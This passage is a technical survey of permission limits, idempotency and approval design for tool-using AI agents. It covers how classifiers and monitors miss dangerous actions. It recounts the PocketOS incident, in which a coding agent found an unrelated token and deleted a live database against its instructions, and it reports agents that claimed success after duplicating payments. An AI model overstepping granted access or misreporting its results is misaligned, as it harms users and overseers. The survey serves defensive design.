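A low attack success rate may just mean that the agent ignored the attack and never tested the rules. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, therefore measured which calls a system would have allowed if the agent had tried them. They generated 3,551 possible calls for AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and labelled each one by whether the task needed it. Their main measure, which they call leakage, gives more weight to more harmful calls:

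```text
leakage = weight of the unneeded calls that the system allows
          / weight of all unneeded calls
```

An unnecessary look at the user's own data has a weight of 1, while an irreversible payment has a weight of 27. The researchers tested five systems. In Permission Assistant, a model predicts for each call whether the user would permit it. In AC4A, a model writes a policy once, at the start of the task. Claude Code's Auto mode has a classifier that blocks irreversible or destructive actions and those outside the environment the user has declared. The others were Progent and CaMeL, which tracks where data comes from. These are the results with Claude Sonnet 5 making the decisions or writing the policies:

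| System | Leakage | Needed calls allowed | Tasks completed, without → with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 96.1% | 85.6% → 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% | 86.6% → 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 87.6% → 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | 85.6% → 50.5% |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | 30.1% | not measured | 92.4% → 89.0% |
| Reference: right tools, any values | 35.5% | 100% | not tested |

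The differences in leakage among the first four are within the margin of error, but agents complete far more tasks with some than with others. AC4A and Progent let through similar amounts of unneeded authority, yet agents completed 37 percentage points fewer tasks with AC4A than with Progent. Progent's leakage figure counts each call once, at the earliest point in the task where it could occur. Its leakage is only 3.4% when calls are counted at every point, because the rules get stricter as the task goes on. The last row shows that a perfect list of tool names, with no limits on input values, would leave more than a third of the harmful authority in place.

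AgentDojo's checks confirmed only 27% of the labels, and the rest follow from how the researchers constructed the calls. Some "unneeded" calls, such as checking a bank balance, are harmless, though the weights reduce their effect.

In one task, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice raising the rent from 1,100 to 1,200 and adjust the rent payment. Progent and AC4A both allowed the correct payment, but they would also have allowed 12,000, 0 or 0.01. CaMeL blocked all of these payments, including the correct one. Permission Assistant allowed only 1,200. The user never mentioned the amount, so a policy based only on the request, like AC4A's, can't include it. Progent can read the notice and tighten its rule, but in this case it didn't restrict the amount.

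### Who should write the limits

Users know what they want, but few will write rules or read many requests for approval. One vendor found that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*.

Developers know the tools but can't foresee each task, so they tend to grant enough permissions to cover any task. The same paper cites a study of 447,000 automated jobs on GitHub that found 99.8% had more permissions than they needed.

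The shop knows what order 1042 cost and how much is refundable, but not what the customer asked the assistant to do. *Beyond OAuth* proposes telling it. In the paper's system, PAuth, the user signs the text of the request and the agent sends it to every service involved. Each service has its own language model translate the request into a short program, from which ordinary code works out the calls the service should expect. For the refund, the shop might derive this:

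```text
let order = shop.getOrder(1042)
assert order.refundable >= 4000
shop.createRefund(1042, 4000, "damaged")
```

The agent can't change the request without breaking the signature. Services also sign the values they return, so another service can check where a number came from. In one of the paper's tasks, a user asks the agent to buy the cheapest item under $80 and pay from a bank account. The request doesn't contain the final amount. The bank accepts the payment only if it matches the basket total the shop signed and the item's price is under $80. Otherwise, it asks the user about the actual amount and recipient. Neither `authorization_details` nor a caveat with a fixed number can express this condition.

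PAuth blocked all 634 calls that deviated from the user's request, such as those that changed the amount or recipient. As originally worded, 71 of 100 ordinary tasks went through without the user being asked anything. The other 29 lacked details or referred to a file, and once the researchers had rewritten them, all 100 went through. That perfect score depends on complete and unambiguous requests, which real customers often don't write. Every service also has to run a language model and can read the whole request, so a shop might learn that the customer wants the £40 to buy the same product from a competitor.

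That leaves the assistant's own model, or another one working for it, to write the limits. The evidence on how well models do this is mixed:

- On a synthetic set of business tasks, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) found that a model and a person agreed very closely on which permissions were needed (a kappa of 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A review traced 10 of their 20 disagreements to mistakes by the person. The model still granted some high-risk permissions unnecessarily.
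- In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), a model that wrote each policy in one attempt got 62.5% of the policies for denying access wrong. It also left out the condition in 60% of policies that depended on ownership. For example, a rule for "the assigned nurse" became a rule for every nurse. For the shop, the equivalent would be letting any customer refund order 1042.
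- *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes earlier work in which leading models withheld access that a task needed while granting access that it didn't.

Checking the form of a policy doesn't ensure that it grants access narrowly. With *Reparo* (2026), a system that feeds a validator's error messages back to the model, 99% to 100% of policies were valid, but a valid policy can still be too broad, for example by letting every nurse read a record.

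Models also vary from run to run. When Sharma and colleagues gave AC4A the same requests three times, its leakage ranged from 9.6% to 13.6%. All four systems that could use the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 allowed fewer of the needed calls with it than with Sonnet 5.

It is easier to stop an attacker from influencing permissions than to prevent errors in them. Progent's initial rules come from the user's request alone. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a similar design for coding agents. Before the model sees any files or tool results, it predicts the most authority the whole task will need. Any agent that helps with part of the task must take its permissions from within that limit.

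The best arrangement is probably for people to write a few fixed rules about the most expensive mistakes and for a model to narrow the permissions further for each task. Progent supports this by checking general rules before the model's, so that the model can't override them. The shop's developer might forbid any refund over £100 through an assistant, and the host program's developer might forbid vouchers to new email addresses. The model then sets the refund limit to £40 on order 1042. If it leaves out the amount, the customer could lose at most the £65 they paid for that order.

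### Harmless permissions that become harmful together

Rules that consider each call separately can let an assistant read a private file and then email it to a stranger, because each call is permitted on its own. The gateway can instead enforce a rule based on the three ingredients that Willison warns about. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* bases its version on Meta's "Rule of Two", under which an agent should have no more than two of these in one session: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to communicate outside or change something. In code, it might look like this:

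```python
after = session.properties | properties_of[call.tool]

if {"untrusted", "sensitive", "acts_outside"} <= after:
    block(call)
else:
    session.properties = after
```

The session never loses a property, because if the assistant reads a private file and then gives up its permission to read files, the contents are still in the model's context and could end up in an email. A second agent working on the same task inherits the properties, because otherwise one agent could read the file and ask the other to send it. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) recommends looking for such combinations across all of a company's agents before they run.

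Applied strictly, the rule would block the £40 refund in the marketplace example. `getOrder` returns the customer's purchase, which is sensitive, and the seller's note, which is untrusted. The gateway would then stop `createRefund` because it changes something. To allow the refund, the shop could offer a version of `getOrder` without the note, or the host program could ask the customer to confirm. The rule also depends on correct labels. If a developer forgets that a tool for loading images can send data in a web address, the gateway won't treat the tool as able to send data out.

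The paper adds a price for getting close to the limit. An agent has a budget, and extra permissions use it up for as long as the agent holds them. The price rises with the share of a forbidden combination that the session already has:

```text
multiplier = 1 / (1 - share)

1 of 3 properties:  1 / (1 - 1/3) = 1.5
2 of 3 properties:  1 / (1 - 2/3) = 3
3 of 3 properties:  forbidden
```

The model can see the prices, so it can choose a cheaper way to do the task or give up a permission early. The paper presents a design but no experiments, so it is unknown whether the model would do so. An earlier test that the paper cites gives reason for doubt, because 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30% of cases. Budgets enforced outside the model would still limit the damage.

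Narrower permissions would also have stopped the attack on GitHub's MCP server. A common type of GitHub token lets an agent use about 40 tools in every repository the user can access, and 16 of those tools can make changes. To summarise the issues in one public repository, the agent needs only two tools that read from that repository. A token restricted to those two tools and that repository would have kept the agent out of the user's private repositories, but the user would have needed a new token for the next task.

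### What OpenAPI leaves out

An OpenAPI file can set one maximum `amount` for all callers and name the scope that `createRefund` needs. But it has no standard way to state that a caller's permission covers only certain orders or amounts. It also can't limit the number of refunds in an hour or forbid a combination of operations.

A client that reads the shop's file therefore can't learn how to request a permission for £40 on order 1042. RFC 9396 doesn't solve this, because each service defines its own permission types and the standard provides no way to look them up. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, proposes that servers publish a JSON Schema for each type along with their other login information. The draft also defines an error, `insufficient_authorization_details`, that lets a server return the permission object the client should have requested. If the assistant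 called `createRefund` with too little authority, the shop could return an object for order 1042 and £40, and the client could use it to request that permission at the login page.

Zehavi's draft, which had reached a new version by June 2026, is not yet a standard, and it covers only the permission. A converter would also need to know which input each limit applies to. OpenAPI allows custom fields that start with `x-`, so the shop could add that information itself:

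```yaml
security:
  - shopLogin: [refunds:write]
x-permission-limits:
  type: shop_refund
  identifier: orderId
  max_amount: amount
```

This invented field links the order and maximum in the permission to `orderId` and `amount` in the call. A converter that supported the field could generate both the login request and a gateway rule from the same file. Other converters would ignore it and request `refunds:write`.

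## Retries, irreversible actions and human approval

A call that stays within every limit can still go wrong on the way. Suppose the assistant requests the £40 refund on order 1042, and the connection closes after 30 seconds without a response. The assistant can't tell which of these has happened:

| What happened | Effect of sending the request again |
|---|---|
| The request never reached the shop | The shop pays once |
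| The shop paid, but its response got lost | The shop may pay twice |
| The request is still waiting in the shop's system | The shop may pay twice, when it gets to the first request |

The shop's own refund limit offers some protection. The customer paid £65, so after one £40 refund only £25 remains, and the shop should refuse a second £40 refund. But if both requests run at the same moment, each may pass the check before the shop records the other, and on an order of £80 or more the limit wouldn't stop the second refund. A refusal can also mislead the model. If the error message gives £25 as the refundable amount, the model may request that too, and the customer gets back the full £65 instead of £40.

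### Which requests a program can repeat

*HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110; Fielding, 2022) defines a method as safe if the caller is only asking to read something. A method is idempotent if several identical requests are meant to have the same effect as one.

| Method | Safe | Idempotent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET | Yes | Yes | Read order 1042 |
| PUT | No | Yes | Replace the delivery address |
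| DELETE | No | Yes | Delete customer 88 |
| POST | No | No | Create a refund |

After a lost connection, a program can repeat an idempotent request automatically. It shouldn't repeat a POST request automatically unless it knows that the request is idempotent or that the server never carried out the first attempt.

An idempotent call can still do harm. Deleting customer 88 twice has the same effect as deleting the customer once, but even one deletion is harmful if it was a mistake. HTTP methods are also hard to use as a guide in MCP, where every tool call over HTTP is a POST request. Calls to `getOrder` and `createRefund` use the same method, so the client needs another way to tell which one it can repeat.

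The obvious precaution is to read the order before retrying. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers. The first payment went through but returned a server error. In one run, the model checked its payments, found the $200 and moved on to the next person. In another, it paid the first coworker again. The test's ordinary grader passed both runs because it checked only that everyone had received a payment of $200.

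Checking whether the first request took effect before sending it again works if that request has already finished. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that this check fails if the request is still waiting. Suppose an assistant waits ten minutes, sees no refund and sends the request again. If the original takes eleven minutes, the shop pays twice. Waiting longer doesn't prevent this unless the shop guarantees a maximum delay. An assistant that never resends the request avoids double payments, but the customer gets no refund if the first request was lost.

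Li tested nine models in simulated services for billing, email and similar work, and deliberately added faults. Each task included an instruction to do everything exactly once.

| Fault | Episodes in which leading models repeated an action |
|---|---|
| The action succeeded, but the response got lost | 0.5% |
| The first request was still in progress | 56% |
| The network delivered one request twice | 74% |

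In the last fault, the model sends one request and sees a normal success message, so the fault isn't the model's mistake. Across the study, agents reported success in 90% of the episodes in which an action had happened twice. When the client retried requests automatically without the model's knowledge, the share of episodes in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. These rates apply to calls that have already hit a fault, and faults are presumably rare in ordinary use.

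### How an idempotency key works

The usual solution is for the client to label each refund with a unique value, called an idempotency key:

```http
POST /v1/orders/1042/refunds HTTP/1.1
Host: api.shop.example
Authorization: Bearer ACCESS-TOKEN
Content-Type: application/json
Idempotency-Key: "3f1c9a52-7b0e-4c1d-9e55-0a6d2c8b7e41"

{"amount": 4000, "reason": "damaged"}
```

If the connection fails, the client sends the same request with the same key. The shop's server handles it roughly like this:

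```python
entry, is_new = keys.get_or_create(customer, key, hash(request))

if is_new:
    entry.response = create_refund(request)
    return entry.response
if entry.request_hash != hash(request):
    return error(422)      # same key, different refund
if entry.response is None:
    return error(409)      # the first request is still running
return entry.response      # already paid, so repeat the answer
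```

The first line has to look up and store the key in one indivisible step, so that two requests arriving together can't both count as new. Then the client can repeat the request after any of the three failures and the shop will pay once. In Li's tests, adding keys to every operation that changes something cut the share of episodes with duplicates from 28% to 4%. Agents used the keys 98% of the time. All the remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key out of the first attempt or changed it for the second.

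*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) sets out the error codes in the code above. It is a draft standard, and services already accept keys in different ways. Stripe uses the `Idempotency-Key` header, PayPal uses a header called `PayPal-Request-Id`, and Square puts the key in the request body. A client also can't assume that a server honours a key just because the server accepts the header.

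Keys also expire. According to Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, the first version of its API keeps them for at least 24 hours. After that, a retry with an old key can start a new payment, so Stripe advises developers to stop retrying and find out what happened. The same advice applies after a status 500 (a server fault), since the payment may have gone through and a retry with the same key only returns the stored error.

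The host program is a better place for the key than the model, because a program can reuse a stored key regardless of how the prompt is worded. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave three OpenAI models the correct key for a timed-out call and, in some prompts, a second, invalid key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". The other two models, Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. The test had only four tasks.

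The host program has to distinguish a retry from a new call. If the model writes `createRefund` twice with the same values, the second call could be either, since a customer with two broken mugs may want two refunds of £10. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates the key from the agent, the action, the inputs and a block of time. That would merge the two mug refunds if they fell in the same block, while a retry in the next block would get a new key and could pay the customer again. A random key avoids both problems if the host program resends the request itself and blocks further refund calls from the model until the result of the first is known.

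### Previews, delays and reversals

An idempotency key prevents a duplicate refund but not a mistaken one. To guard against mistakes, the shop can offer a preview, delay the action or provide a way to reverse it. A preview of deleting customer 88 could list the orders and saved addresses that would disappear. With a delay, the shop hides the record at once but erases it two days later. A reversal is a new action that compensates for the old one, such as charging the customer's card £40 to recover a mistaken refund. It may fail or need the customer's consent, and it isn't possible for a sent email. Li counted a duplicate payment as a duplicate even if the agent refunded it later, because the customer had still paid twice for a while.

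An OpenAPI file can declare part of this:

| Protection | What OpenAPI can declare | What has to go in a description or custom field |
|---|---|---|
| Safe retry | The method, and a required header for the key | How long the shop keeps keys, and what it does with repeats |
| Preview | An input such as `dryRun`, or a separate operation | That the preview changes nothing |
| Delayed deletion | Status 202 (accepted but not yet done) | How long the delay lasts and how to cancel |
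| Reversal | Another operation, such as `restoreCustomer` | Which operation it reverses, and until when |

The example shop's file gives status 204 for `deleteCustomer`, which under RFC 9110 means that the server has carried out the deletion. But the standard doesn't require the server to destroy the data, so a reader of the file can't tell whether a mistaken deletion could be reversed.

A converter can also undo the benefit of a declared key. If it treats `Idempotency-Key` as an ordinary input, the model has to invent the value. If the generated handler creates a new key every time it runs, a second call from the model issues a second refund. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes making keys compulsory for every tool that changes something. Each tool's definition would list the inputs from which the framework calculates the key. This guarantees a key for every call to such a tool, but it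 too could merge the two mug refunds.

### What MCP's four hints declare

MCP has its own labels for the effects of a tool. A server can attach four hints to each definition:

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | How a client might use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | The change may remove or overwrite something | true | Show a warning first |
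| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same inputs has no further effect | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems or people | true | Check the result for untrusted content |

A client that follows the defaults treats an unlabelled tool as one that may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world.

For `createRefund` without an idempotency key, the shop should set `readOnlyHint` and `idempotentHint` to false. The right value for `destructiveHint` is less clear. The Model Context Protocol maintainers advise developers to mark tools that make only additive changes as not destructive. A refund adds a record and overwrites nothing, so `"destructiveHint": false` would be defensible, but the refund also takes £40 out of the shop's account. A client that asks for confirmation only before destructive tools would then send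 the refund without asking.

A dishonest server can put a read-only label on a tool that deletes files, so clients must not trust these labels unless they come from a trusted server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a label it can't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore labels from untrusted servers. The final rule lets each client decide how much weight to give them.

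In March 2026, the maintainers said that hints can trigger confirmation prompts, help users understand a tool, and serve as one input to a company's policy, such as a ban on running destructive tools without approval. At the time, no MCP client let users filter tools by hint or showed the hints in approval prompts. The closest feature was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had enabled.

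Five proposals at the time would have added more labels, including ones for secrets, unsafe output and data sensitivity. GitHub and OpenAI wrote the one on trust and sensitivity after finding gaps in their own use of MCP. An interest group now reviews such proposals but can only make recommendations. Its charter, published by the Model Context Protocol project, also includes the question of labels on individual results. Such labels would suit `getOrder`, where only the seller's note is untrusted.

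The main criticism is that a label doesn't enforce anything, and the maintainers agree. They argue that a proposal that is useful only when the label is true belongs in the authorization system or the software that runs the tool. Stacklok (2026) suggests that a registry could compare hints with a server's source code before listing the server. The company runs such a registry, so it would gain from the idea, but the check would catch honest mistakes as well as lies. It couldn't cover a remote server whose operator runs different code from what the registry examined.

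### A rule for when to ask

Hints describe a tool, but whether to interrupt someone also depends on the size of the possible loss. A simple rule compares the expected loss with the cost of the question:

```text
ask if  p × L > c

p = probability that the call is wrong
L = loss if it is wrong
c = cost of asking
```

Suppose 0.5% of calls are wrong, and a question takes a minute of the customer's time, worth 25p.

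| Call | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| £40 refund | 0.005 × £40 = £0.20 | Send it |
| Deletion that would cost £5,000 | 0.005 × £5,000 = £25 | Ask |

At these values, the host program should ask whenever the possible loss is above £50. If deletion is delayed and people notice and cancel 90% of mistaken deletions in time, the expected loss falls from £25 to £2.50, which still justifies asking.

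The rule treats errors as accidents, but an attacker who controls the seller's note will aim for the most expensive call available, so an error rate measured on ordinary requests doesn't apply. The attacker can also stay under the threshold by making 125 refunds of £40, which add up to the same £5,000. The error rate is also hard to measure for rare operations. Even 600 test deletions without a mistake would show only that the rate is probably below 0.5%. Some losses fall on people who aren't asked for approval, such as a customer when a shop employee's assistant deletes their record.

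The rule also assumes that the person who answers will notice the mistake.

### Whether people notice dangerous actions

Anthropic has published the most data on this, from its coding assistant Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

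An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so people may be more careful with their own files. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline over a session, which means that every unnecessary approval prompt makes the necessary ones less useful.

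Asking is therefore worthwhile only if p × L × d exceeds c, where d is the chance that the person catches the mistake. With d at 13.6%, asking about the £5,000 deletion is worth £3.40 instead of £25, and the loss above which asking is worthwhile rises from £50 to about £370.

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, whose classifier reviews calls in the user's place. Since August 2026 it has been the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that later versions extend this to every plan. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the steps:

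1. Fixed rules allow tools that only read, and edits to files inside the project.
2. For everything else, a fast check gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the fast check objects, the classifier reasons about the action before it decides.
4. After a block, Claude looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program asks the user.

The classifier reads the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's explanations or the tool results, so hostile text in a result can't influence it directly. But it also can't check facts. If the customer asks for a refund on "my last order", the classifier can't determine whether Claude looked up order number 1042 or invented it.

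How well auto mode performs depends heavily on the test:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary calls by Anthropic's staff | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| The commands shown to the 1,053 testers | Missed 11% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |
| 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far | Missed 17% |
| 128 deliberately ambiguous server tasks | Missed 81% |

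Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes the independent test that produced the last result. One reason for that result was that many risky changes were file edits, which skip the classifier. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be half as high or nearly twice as high. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a request to "clean up" proposed code doesn't authorize overwriting the project's history.

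Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Still, an automatic reviewer seems clearly better than a person who clicks through dozens of prompts, at least when the danger is obvious. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which makes sense if those are the only approvals they're asked for.

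### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. Its founder described the incident in Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, and it was working on a routine task in a test environment. When a login didn't match, it decided to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. It searched for a credential, found a token in an unrelated file and sent this kind of request:

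```http
POST /graphql/v2 HTTP/1.1
Host: backboard.railway.app
Authorization: Bearer TOKEN-FROM-AN-UNRELATED-FILE

{"query": "mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: \"...\") }"}
```

The volume held the live data, and the deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, but the rental companies had no record of the bookings.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) gives Railway's account. The two accounts agree on the request, the token's excessive access and the lack of any delay.

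| Safeguard | State on the day |
|---|---|
| Instructions against destructive commands | In place, but the agent deleted the volume anyway |
| Limited token | Crane had created it to manage web domains, but it covered the whole account |
| Confirmation by the API | None |
| 48-hour delay before deletion | Only for deletions through Railway's website |
| Backups | The deletion made the ordinary ones appear lost, but Railway kept others elsewhere |

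Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. The agent's written "confession" is weak evidence of its reasons, because a model asked to explain a past action produces a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the actual cause.

Crane first restored a three-month-old backup. Railway recovered the data within days, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API and attributes the change to this incident (Railway, 2026).

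MCP's hints would have made no difference, since the agent bypassed Railway's MCP server and called the API directly. The HTTP method didn't distinguish the deletion from a read either, because Railway's API uses GraphQL, where both usually go through POST to the same address. An approval prompt before the command might have helped, but the person would have had to recognise the live database from a volume's identifier. A token limited to managing web domains would have prevented the deletion, and delaying the deletion would have made it easy to reverse.

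### Approving a call, a plan or a budget

Asking fewer and better questions seems to keep people's attention. Suppose a customer wants to return items from three orders, and 8 of the assistant's 20 calls change something.

| | What the customer approves | Questions | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each call | "Refund £40 on order 1042?" | 8 | The customer stops reading |
| Plan | All eight changes, listed together | 1 | A later result makes the plan wrong |
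| Budget | "Up to £100 in refunds today" | 1 | The assistant refunds the wrong item within the limit |

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of single actions. This suggests that people read plans more carefully, though many may just want a different approach. Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous single command, but nobody seems to have tested whether they notice a dangerous step in a plan. A plan protects the customer only if the host program checks each later call against it. Otherwise the assistant can show one plan and carry out another. Railway's website similarly collects changes that people make and shows them for review before any take effect.

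A budget suits refunds and purchases because money adds up. It also stops an attacker from splitting a large theft into small refunds. It is no use for deletions or private data, where a single call can do all the damage. The host program can combine the methods:

```python
if call.tool in always_ask:              # such as deleteCustomer
    ask(call)
elif call in approved_plan:
    send(call, key=new_key())
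elif call.amount <= budget.remaining:
    budget.remaining -= call.amount
    send(call, key=new_key())
else:
    ask(call)
```

The program subtracts the £40 before it sends the refund. If the request times out, it shouldn't add the money back until the shop confirms that no refund took place and that the first request can no longer go through.
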